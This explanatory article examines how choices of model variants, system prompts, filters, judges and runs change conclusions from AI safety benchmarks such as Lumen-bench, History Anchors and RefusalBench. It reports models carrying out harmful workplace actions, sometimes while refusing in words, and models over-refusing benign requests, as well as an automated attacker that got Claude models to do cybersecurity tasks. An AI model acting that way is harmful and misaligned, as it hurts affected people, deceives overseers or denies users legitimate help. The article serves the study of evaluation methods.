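# Comparing safety behaviour across frontier AI model families: how the choice of runs, variants and models changes the conclusion

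## What safety rates count, and what a comparison claims

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon or with falsifying an employee's record. A safety benchmark tests how well that training worked. Researchers send the same fixed list of prompts to several models and count how often each one refuses, or how often it does the harmful thing. Newer benchmarks also give the models tools, such as a function that deletes files, and record what the models do with them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, uses the resulting percentages in grading nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Researchers also use them to argue about whether bigger models are safer than small ones.

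Two readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same results without making an arithmetic error. They may differ on whether to average over all the models or look only at each company's best, or on whether the question is about the prompts on the list or prompts in general. Seeing the raw data makes these disagreements easier to follow.

### The table behind the rates

The raw data form a three-dimensional table of models, items and runs. An item is one test prompt or scenario, and a run is one attempt by one model at one item. Some groups release the whole table. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page from a Stanford lab, covers the individual responses of 81 models to 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence.

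A judge (which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model) decides for each cell whether the model refused or complied and whether what it did was safe. An invented example with two models, three items and two runs is small enough to count by hand.

| Item | Model A, run 1 | Model A, run 2 | Model B, run 1 | Model B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete e-mails that a court has demanded (harmful) | refused, safe | refused, safe | complied, unsafe | refused, unsafe |
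| Reject every pregnant applicant (harmful) | refused, safe | refused, safe | complied, unsafe | refused, safe |
| Delete duplicate e-mails (harmless) | refused, safe | complied, safe | complied, safe | complied, safe |

The refusal rate is the share of runs in which the model declines. On the two harmful items, Model A refused in all four runs and Model B in two of four. The unsafe-action rate is the share of runs in which the model carries out the action defined as harmful. A did this in none of those runs and B in three. B's two rates add up to more than 100% because in one run it declined in words but deleted the e-mails anyway. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, which A did in one of its two runs on the third item. A single refusal rate across all six runs of each model would mix over-refusals with appropriate refusals of harmful requests.

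Published rates work the same way. The Future of Life Institute reports that GPT-5.5 scored 93% and Mistral Large 40% on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts that a model should refuse. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) measured unsafe actions in 100 scenarios. In each, the model reads a log of three harmful steps already taken, then picks one of four next actions, two of which are unsafe. Claude Opus 4.7 never picked an unsafe action.

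Scale AI's *Fortress* measures over-refusal by pairing each dangerous prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a much lower (better) risk score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13 out of 100 against 38, but it also refused 21% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found a similar pattern in actions. Five proprietary configurations did the harm in at most 3.6% of risky tasks, but three of them finished only 24 to 66% of the matching harmless tasks, so part of their low harm rate comes from doing less overall.

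### Models, families and variants

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases in one line, such as GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. The flagship is the most capable generally available model in a family at a given date. The Future of Life Institute used Claude Opus 4.7 to represent Anthropic in evidence it collected up to June 2026, but by December Claude Fable 5.2 had become the flagship.

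A model such as Claude Opus 4.7 can have many variants. A variant is one testable configuration: the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), version date, reasoning setting, system prompt, safeguards and access route. The system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator puts before the user's message, and small changes to it can have large effects. Rodríguez Salgado tested two variants of Opus 4.7 that differed by one sentence, which told the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the log. Adding that sentence raised the model's unsafe choices from 0 to 91 out of 100.

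Safeguards can matter as much as wording. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the refusals Claude Opus 5 writes from the blocks imposed by a filter on Anthropic's side. On one over-refusal suite, the filter stopped 17.4% of the prompts and the model declined another 6.2%. A test of the same weights without the filter could give quite different results.

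The model set is the models that a comparison includes, such as the 17 from six providers in *History Anchors*. A held-out model is one that was not used to write or select the items, tune the scoring or form the hypothesis. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) used one group of models to steer the writing of test prompts and a second group to select among them, then ranked a held-out third group that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They are kept separate because models whose behaviour shaped the test data may have an advantage on the test, a concern raised in *JMedEthicBench* (2026).

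Below, "holdout" always means a model set aside for testing. Rodríguez Salgado uses the word differently, calling six models "holdouts" because the unsafe log never had its full effect on them. Those six were in the study from the beginning.

### How far models differ

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger comparisons of unsafe actions. It gave each model 108 workplace requests that are plainly wrong, such as screening out female job applicants or destroying evidence ahead of a lawsuit, along with 21 ordinary office tools it could use to carry them out. Every request came in five languages and six versions, one plain and five with a line of social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department had already approved. Each version was run under two system prompts, only one of which told the model to refuse unethical requests. Each model was therefore tested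 on 6,480 cases (108 × 5 × 6 × 2), with one run per case.

A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read the request, the reply and the tool calls. It marked a case harmful if the calls carried out the harm, whatever the reply said. This rule mattered because in 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the tested model refused or objected in words but did the harmful thing anyway. A human rater labelled 83 of the Portuguese cases and agreed with the judge on 74 of them about whether the case was harmful, but nobody made the same check in the other four languages. The team excluded 32 runs with malformed output from the rates and did not count them as refusals.

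Across the 30 models the harmful-action rate runs from 0.00% to 45.99%. Some of the entries:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | closed | 0.00% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | closed | 0.00% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | open | 0.08% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | open | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | open | 0.28% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | closed | 1.50% |
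| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | closed | 2.31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | closed | 6.36% |
| Mistral-Large-2512 | Mistral | open | 8.41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | open | 27.55% |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | open | 45.99% |

Anybody can download the weights of an "open" model, while the developer of a "closed" model keeps them private. In the table, the two groups separate only at the extremes. The four lowest rates all belong to closed models and the nine highest all belong to open ones, but ten open-weight models, all below 1%, have lower rates than five of the nine closed models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a separate test of agents with 12 models, also found no clean split. Its worst model was open, but the high-risk group also included closed models, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 did better than several closed ones.

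A model can have a misuse rate of zero because it is unable to use the tools. To check for this, Bonás and colleagues matched 11 of their requests with legitimate tasks that require the same operations. Across all models, 82.8% of attempts at these legitimate tasks succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another of the models at 0.00%, completed all 110 of its attempts, so inability to use the tools does not explain its zero, at least on those 11 tasks.

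### Four claims from one table

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that a benchmark result rarely reaches a consequential claim in one step, and argues that each step needs evidence of its own. For comparisons of model safety, four claims are worth keeping apart:

1. These models differed on these items.
2. They would differ on similar items.
3. One developer's family is safer than another's.
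4. Frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time, behave this way in general.

The first kind of claim requires only that every model faces the same items under the same scoring, with enough runs to show that the gap would persist if the identical test were repeated. It doesn't matter where the items came from. *Lumen-bench* easily supports such a claim about Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.4. On the same 6,480 cases, Qwen3-14B took roughly 2,980 harmful actions and GPT-5.4 took none.

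The second claim also requires the items to represent similar items that nobody ran. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty about which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

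Even very similar versions of a test can give different results. With a neutral system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafe actions in 76% of Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%, a gap of 28 points. When the same four options appeared in a different order, the rates were 47% and 42%, a gap of 5 points. Translation can change the rates even more. Under the prompt that told it to refuse unethical requests, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions in 1.23% of the English cases in *Lumen-bench* and 40.22% of the Hindi ones, so an English-only test would have made it look like one of the safer models.

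It helps to know which items a benchmark's makers kept and which they discarded. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten benchmarks and found that seven left out between a fifth and nearly all of the population they drew from. In one of them, restoring the excluded entries reversed the order of two models. This is a reason for caution, not an estimate of how often rankings flip, because none of the ten is a safety benchmark, and the reversal was the only one in 15 comparisons and disappeared under a different scoring method.

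Deniz and colleagues ranked models by their average score on nine existing safety tests and again on newly written harmful prompts, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. Much of the mismatch arose because seven of the tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the other two measured whether its output contains harmful language. When only the seven refusal tests were used, the rankings agreed fairly well. The nine-test average was therefore accurate as a summary of those tests but a poor predictor of refusal on new prompts.

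A claim about model families needs a rule for which variants represent each family, and adding more test items does not supply one. In the same table, GPT-5.4 is safer than Qwen3-14B by 46 points, but GPT-4.1-mini is less safe than Qwen3.5-27B (6.36% against 0.25%), so whether OpenAI's models look safer than Alibaba's depends on which pair is compared. Anthropic's only entry in *Lumen-bench* is Haiku 4.5, a small model, and there is no particular reason to think that it represents Anthropic's other models. In *History Anchors*, with the added sentence about consistency, Haiku chose unsafe actions in 14% of scenarios, Opus 4.7 in 91% and Sonnet 4.6 in 98%.

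The Future of Life Institute takes the common way out and lets one flagship stand for each company in the benchmark part of its index. That settles who represents the family but not what "safer" means. Alibaba's flagship has the best average on HELM Safety, a suite of five safety tests from Stanford, and Z.ai's has the best on AIR-Bench. Anthropic's leads on the other two collections. (The benchmarks are four of 37 indicators, and the reviewers weigh them as they see fit, so the overall grades rest on a good deal besides.)

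The fourth claim treats the models themselves as a sample, usually one chosen for convenience. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using models to grade language learners' writing, Kishore (2026) explains two ways to treat the models, and the same logic applies to safety comparisons. A researcher may treat them as a fixed panel, so that the conclusions hold only for that panel, or as draws from a wider population, so that disagreement among the models counts as uncertainty about the conclusion. Kishore asks authors to state which they mean. For *Lumen-bench* the fixed reading is safer because 15 of its 30 models come from Alibaba and OpenAI, so a plain average gives those two developers as much weight as the other seven together.

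Paper titles often imply a broader scope than the data support. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) is based on four models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) also has a broad title, but its text limits the results to one aggregator's catalogue, frozen on 6 October 2026, and does not extend them to deployed models at large. Testing more models would not by itself justify a general claim, because a combined rate can hide differences between models. In *SayDo* (2026), the combined unsafe-action rate of six models rose from 14% in chat to 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm, but the closed-weight models among them showed no measurable rise.

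## Choosing which version stands for a family

Safety rates vary within a model family. The developer releases the family in several sizes, replaces each size every few months, and offers the same model through products with different instructions and filters. Any of these differences can change the rate of refusals or unsafe actions, sometimes by more than the gap between two developers' models.

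### The parts of a variant

Models in a family differ most visibly in size. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish parameter counts (the number of learned weights), so researchers use product tiers such as nano, mini or flagship instead, as Rodríguez Salgado does in *History Anchors*. Tiers rank models by size but don't show how much larger one is than another, and models in a family differ in more than size. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an earlier version number than Claude Opus 4.7, so a difference in their behaviour could come from size, from changes in Anthropic's training between versions, or from both. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano make a cleaner comparison because they share a version number.

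Version dates matter because new versions come out often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Even the version name doesn't fully identify what was tested, because a developer can change the prompts and filters around a model without renaming it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the safety report published with the model, describes the company's own product results as a snapshot of early June. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic issued a correction because it had already changed how one set of filters behaved.

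The tests also change from one card to the next. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of harmful requests according to the June card and 99.54% according to the September one. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates to its tests, and some filters that were on in the June run were off in the September run. That one-point difference is as large as the whole spread among the four Claude models Anthropic compared on the site in September. Someone who compared one model's rate from the June card with another's from the September card could easily mistake a change in the test for a difference between models.

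Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user or developer can often choose how much. Rodríguez Salgado switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. Capability tables tend to use high reasoning settings instead. For example, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports benchmark scores at each model's highest available effort unless a note gives another setting. Putting a safety rate measured without reasoning next to a capability score measured at full effort treats two variants of a model as one.

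Reasoning settings can't always be matched across models. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 only with reasoning on. For models that allow both settings, the company pools runs with and without reasoning in its safety tables, so an Opus or Sonnet rate can be an average over two variants, while the Fable rate covers only runs with reasoning.

The system prompt and the access route usually change together. A company that calls a model through the API, the interface for other people's software, writes its own system prompt or leaves it out. People on claude.ai get Anthropic's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has results for both routes, on single harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The figures are the share of responses that did not help with the harm:

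| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Fable 5.1 ranks last of the five on the API but nearly ties for first on claude.ai. Its rate of harmful responses falls from 5.33% on the API to 0.47% on claude.ai, which Anthropic credits to the safety instructions in the site's system prompt. In longer simulated conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1's rate of appropriate handling rose from 84% to 100%. Its refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34%.

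Most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give practical details meant to reduce harm, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many of these answers as failures. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is the least safe Claude model. But the 94.67% is the more relevant number for a company that builds on the API without writing its own safety instructions.

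### One model under two names

A developer can release the same model as two products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anybody can use it. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it.

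Whether paired models should be one entry in a comparison or two depends on what the test is about. For the pair released in June, Anthropic measured harmless response rates on general harmful requests through the API of 96.94% for Fable 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ on cybersecurity because Fable 5's filters detect such questions and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so a user who asks Fable 5 for this kind of work gets results close to Opus 4.8's.

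Filters can also make the most capable model look the safest. Anthropic used an automated attacker to try to get several Claude models, each with its normal safeguards, to do short cybersecurity tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had picked tasks that its older models could usually do, so Fable's low figure reflects blocking rather than a lack of skill.

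The hand-over to another model can lead testers to score the wrong one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. A benchmark of dangerous prompts would presumably trigger them far more often. After a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's help page. A tester who runs a ten-turn conversation in the app could therefore be scoring Fable for two turns and Opus for eight.

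The route matters here as well. With Fable 5.2, most of Anthropic's apps send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, whereas Anthropic leaves API customers to set up the fallback themselves. The same prompt can therefore produce an older model's answer in the app and a block on the API. (Whether a block counts as a refusal is a matter for the scoring rules.)

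Model names also need checking, because their use varies between sources. When Anthropic distinguishes the two names in the September card's section on harmful requests, it uses "Mythos 5.1" for API results without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" for claude.ai results. It ran both without the extra production safeguards, so a "Fable 5.1" figure in that section leaves out the filters that separate Fable from Mythos in the released products. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the model Mythos by default and Fable only where the difference is important.

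### Flagships and small siblings in *History Anchors*

Rodríguez Salgado tested enough versions of each family to show how much the choice between them can matter. The 100 scenarios are split evenly across ten fields, including healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. The two safe actions are repairing the damage and pausing for a reviewer, and the two unsafe ones are continuing the harmful course and escalating it.

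Each of the 17 models was tested on every scenario once with the neutral system prompt and once with the added sentence about consistency. Rodríguez Salgado set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0. The models chose from listed options, with no tools and no real consequences.

The sentence has little effect without the harmful history. When Rodríguez Salgado kept it but made all three earlier steps safe, no model chose unsafe actions in more than 8% of scenarios. The number of harmful steps needed to produce unsafe behaviour varies between developers. With one harmful step in the log, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of unsafe choices rose from 4% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at or below 3% and reached 76% only when there were two.

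The main results, with three harmful steps:

| Family | Model | Neutral prompt | Consistency prompt | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% | 91 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% | 98 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 96 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% | 93 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% | 22 |
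| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% | 3 |
| OpenAI, older | GPT-4.1 | 13% | 87% | 74 |
| OpenAI, older | GPT-4o | 4% | 85% | 81 |
| OpenAI, older | GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% | 36 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% | 24 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 100% | 59 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% | 50 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 93% | 56 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% | 75 |
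| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34% | 83% | 49 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Flash | 13% | 55% | 42 |

The average rate at which frontier models choose unsafe actions under the consistency prompt depends on which model represents each family. It is about 95% for the five flagships (Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Max) and about 54% for the smallest current model in each family (Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Flash). Across all 17 models, it is about 76%.

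Anthropic and OpenAI account for four-fifths of the 42-point difference between flagships and small siblings. The drop from flagship to smallest sibling is 77 points for Anthropic, 89 for OpenAI, 37 for Alibaba, 5 for DeepSeek and zero for Google. The finding that small models are safer here therefore comes mostly from Haiku and nano.

The choice of version also changes how developers compare. OpenAI's flagship looks slightly worse than Alibaba's, at 96% against 92%, but the gap is only four scenarios in a hundred, so the two are best treated as about equally bad. OpenAI's smallest model looks far safer than Alibaba's, at 7% against 55%.

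Under the neutral prompt, the choice of model within each family hardly affects the ranking. Among flagships, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at 0%, followed by Alibaba at 17%, DeepSeek at 48% and Google at 76%. The order is the same among the smallest models, with rates of 0%, 4%, 13%, 37% and 41%. A comparison of families can be robust to this choice under one system prompt but not under another, even with identical models and scenarios.

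### Is the flagship the most affected sibling?

Rodríguez Salgado claims in the abstract that the flagship is the most affected model in every aligned family. "Aligned" here roughly means that the flagship almost never chooses an unsafe action under the neutral prompt. Only two families, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, meet that definition.

The table supports the claim for OpenAI, where GPT-5.5 rose by 96 points, GPT-5.4 by 93, mini by 22 and nano by 3. It doesn't for Anthropic, where Sonnet 4.6 rose by 98 points and the more capable Opus 4.7 by 91. Rodríguez Salgado counts both Sonnet and Opus as flagships, and under that definition a weaker claim still holds, that the bigger Claude models changed far more than the smallest one.

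Sonnet's lead over Opus may not reflect a real difference. When Rodríguez Salgado shuffled the order of the four options, Sonnet's rate fell to 91%, the same as Opus's original rate. Rodríguez Salgado did not rerun Opus with the options shuffled.

In the Google and DeepSeek families, the share of scenarios with unsafe actions rose more for the smaller model. It rose by 59 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 56 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 50 for V4 Pro. This is partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro already chose unsafe actions in 76% of scenarios under the neutral prompt, so its 24-point rise was the largest possible.

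Shuffling the options lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's neutral rate and widens its rise from 24 points to 53. Rodríguez Salgado writes that every model's rise stays within a few points of its original value, which is wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rise grows from 50 points to 56, the same as V4 Flash's rise in the original order.

The flagship has the highest final rate under the consistency prompt in the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba families, and Google's two models tie at 100%. The flagship has the largest rise only in the OpenAI and Alibaba families. The rise is the better measure of how strongly the added sentence affects a model. The final rate matters more for deciding whether to deploy a model where such a sentence might appear, because a model that was already unsafe can show only a small rise.

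Rodríguez Salgado suggests that flagships move more because they are better at picking up a pattern from their context and extending it, a skill that also makes them good at long tasks with tools. That is plausible for the Claude and GPT models, but the study doesn't test it. Being small isn't enough to protect a model, since Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash ended at 100% and 93%.

The small models that did resist also had weaknesses. In a scenario about hiding a cluster of infections from public health officials, 16 of the 17 models, including Haiku 4.5, chose an unsafe action under the consistency prompt; the exception was GPT-5.4 nano. In another, about a student's manipulated thesis data, nine models, including all five flagships, went as far as backdating a document to cover up the manipulation, while Haiku, mini and nano handed over the raw data.

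### The same condition, run twice

GPT-5.4 mini chose unsafe actions in 22% of scenarios in the main experiment. In the later experiment on how much harmful history it takes, the arm with three harmful steps and the consistency prompt looks identical to the main condition, yet mini's rate there was 5%. Other models moved as well:

| Model | Main experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | about 70% |
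| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 55% | about 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 7% | 3% |

The remaining 11 models all reached at least 95% in the later experiment, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had been at 83%.

Rodríguez Salgado doesn't explain the gap for mini. For Opus, the paper suggests that its sensitivity to harmful history is more graded than Sonnet's. But a graded response to the number of harmful steps would not produce two different rates at the same number of steps.

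Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. Fewer than one in a thousand pairs of independent 100-scenario samples would differ by as much as mini's two results did, and mini was tested on the same scenarios both times at temperature 0, so chance should have even less effect. The later experiment may have worded the harmful steps differently, or the provider may have changed the model behind the name between the two experiments. The first step in checking would be to compare their prompts and dates.

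The flagships still score well above their small siblings when the later figures are used. The smallest siblings average between 54% and 56%, and the flagships between 90% and 94%. These averages are ranges because the paper reports several models' scores only as "at least 95%". The order among the flagships does change. All five were within nine points of each other in the main experiment, and Opus alone then moved by about 21 points.

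### Newer versions and other tests

Successive versions of a model can differ in safety as much as models of different sizes in the same family. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated work tasks, in which a simulated user pressed the model for up to four turns. It ran each task under each of two system prompts, one that told the model it was trusted to act independently and one that stressed prohibited actions and risks. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved unsafely in more than 70% of episodes, while its successor, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did so substantially less often.

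DeepSeek V4 Pro also had a lower rate than DeepSeek V3.2, but both ranked in the middle of the models tested. This comparison is less clean than the one between the two Gemini Flash models, because V4 comes in Pro and Flash tiers and the team tested only the Pro. The team warns that its results are a snapshot of particular versions and shouldn't be read as a permanent ranking.

A newer version of a model can be less safe than the one before it. Claude Fable 5.1 did more than two points worse than Fable 5 on harmful requests through the API. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on its tests of harmful and harmless requests, though it changed the safeguards between the two. A rate for one version is therefore weak evidence about a version released months later, and it is hard to guess whether that rate will be too high or too low.

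The link between size and safety is just as uneven, so a model's size isn't a reliable guide to how safe it is compared with others in its family. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had the two lowest unsafe rates in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, both below 10%. In *History Anchors*, the same two models are 84 points apart under the consistency prompt and both at 0% under the neutral one. In *Lumen-bench*, GPT-4.1-mini took harmful actions about four times as often as the larger GPT-4.1. In Anthropic's September automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Opus 5 did slightly better than the more capable Mythos 5.1, which did better than Sonnet 5.

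### Flagships only, or small models too

A good argument for testing only flagships is that the most capable model can do the most damage when its safety training fails. In the Firefox test, for example, Mythos 5 produced working attacks ten times as often as Opus 4.8. New failures may also show up first in flagships. A tester who ran *History Anchors* only on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano would have seen rates of 14% and 7% and largely missed the problem.

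However, the flagship is often not the model that people use. Small models are cheap, so they suit high-volume work such as sorting emails or answering customers. Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. A model that handles most of the traffic can take more harmful actions in total than a rarely used one, even if its unsafe-action rate is lower.

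The fallback arrangement strengthens the case for testing older and smaller models. When Fable 5.2's filters flag a question about cybersecurity or biology in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers it. Many safety benchmarks consist of such questions. When a user asks a dangerous question, the older model's safety may matter more than the flagship's.

If the budget covers only one model per developer and the concern is severe misuse, the flagship is the right choice, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about the developer's whole range. Adding the smallest current model in the family costs relatively little, and in *History Anchors* it would have given a different impression of three of the five developers.

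### Matching the variant to the claim

The choice of variant should follow from what the comparison is supposed to show:

| Claim | Variants to test |
|---|---|
| The most capable public model resists misuse | The flagship as sold, with its default safeguards, at its highest reasoning setting |
| Training made the model itself safe | The same weights without filters or a system prompt |
| People who use a product rarely get harmful help | That product through its own app, with its own system prompt and fallback, on a stated date |
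| Larger models are safer, or less safe | Every tier of one version, with the same prompt and reasoning setting |
| A developer's models are getting safer | The same tier in successive versions, all rerun on one edition of the test |
| One developer's family is safer than another's | At least the flagship and the smallest current sibling of each, chosen before seeing results |

To compare whole families, the tester should choose the pairs in advance, matching flagship with flagship and smallest model with smallest model. The results support a claim about the families only if the same developer does better in both pairs, by more than the rates vary between repeated runs. In *History Anchors*, the comparison of OpenAI with Google meets this standard under the neutral prompt, where the rates are 0% for OpenAI's flagship and 76% for Google's, and 4% and 41% for their small models. The comparison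 of OpenAI with Alibaba does not meet it under the consistency prompt, because the flagships are nearly level and only the small models differ. The tester can still report that GPT-5.4 nano was much safer than Qwen 3.6 Flash in these scenarios, but only as a claim about those two models.

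## Scoring refusals and unsafe actions alike for every model

Two models that behave identically can get different safety rates because the judge labelling their replies makes mistakes. If the judge is harsher on one model's style of answer, the comparison shows a gap that doesn't exist. If it misses most harmful replies, a real gap looks smaller. Averaging over more runs or models doesn't remove these mistakes, because they are in the labels being averaged.

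### How *RefusalBench* scores a reply

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether 19 models would help with protein design. Their 141 prompts form 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple set the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, and only the target changes. In the benign version it is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version it comes from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium. In the dual-use version it is a toxin or comes from a pathogen under especially tight controls. ("Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.)

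Each model answered every prompt five times in May 2026, at temperature 0.7 and with the same short system prompt, which described it as a helpful computational biology assistant. Three judge models, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, placed each reply in one of five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (deflecting, or answering a changed version of the task), direct refusal, or no usable response. Each reply received the majority label, or the strictest one if all three judges disagreed. No judge graded a model from its own company.

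The strict refusal rate ranges from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, but the paper defines "strict" in three ways. In the published tables, it means direct and indirect refusals. Elsewhere it means direct refusals and non-responses, or all three classes together. The definition doesn't affect the four Claude models' rate on dual-use prompts, which is 100%, because the council recorded a direct refusal every time. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate on those prompts is 31.0%, 42.1% or 45.9% depending on the definition, which is 54 to 69 percentage points below Claude's.

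### Youden's J

Kimi K2.6 refused more prompts than any other model, including 91.5% of the benign ones. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, accounts for this by subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts from the refusal rate on prompts that a model should refuse. A model that refuses exactly the right prompts has a J of 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often has a J of 0.

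Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the highest of the 19. Kimi's is 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038. Grok ranks only seventh on overall refusal because the six models above it refused far more benign prompts and somewhat more dual-use ones.

The last two columns below give J with two different sets of prompts standing for the ones a model should refuse.

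| Model | Benign | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | Should-refuse set | J, dual-use | J, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100.0% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
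| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 89.3% | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The overall refusal rate rose from 75% for Opus 4.6 to 91% for Opus 4.7, but this does not by itself mean that Opus 4.7 is safer. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 refused in most runs were benign.

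### Which prompts should a model refuse?

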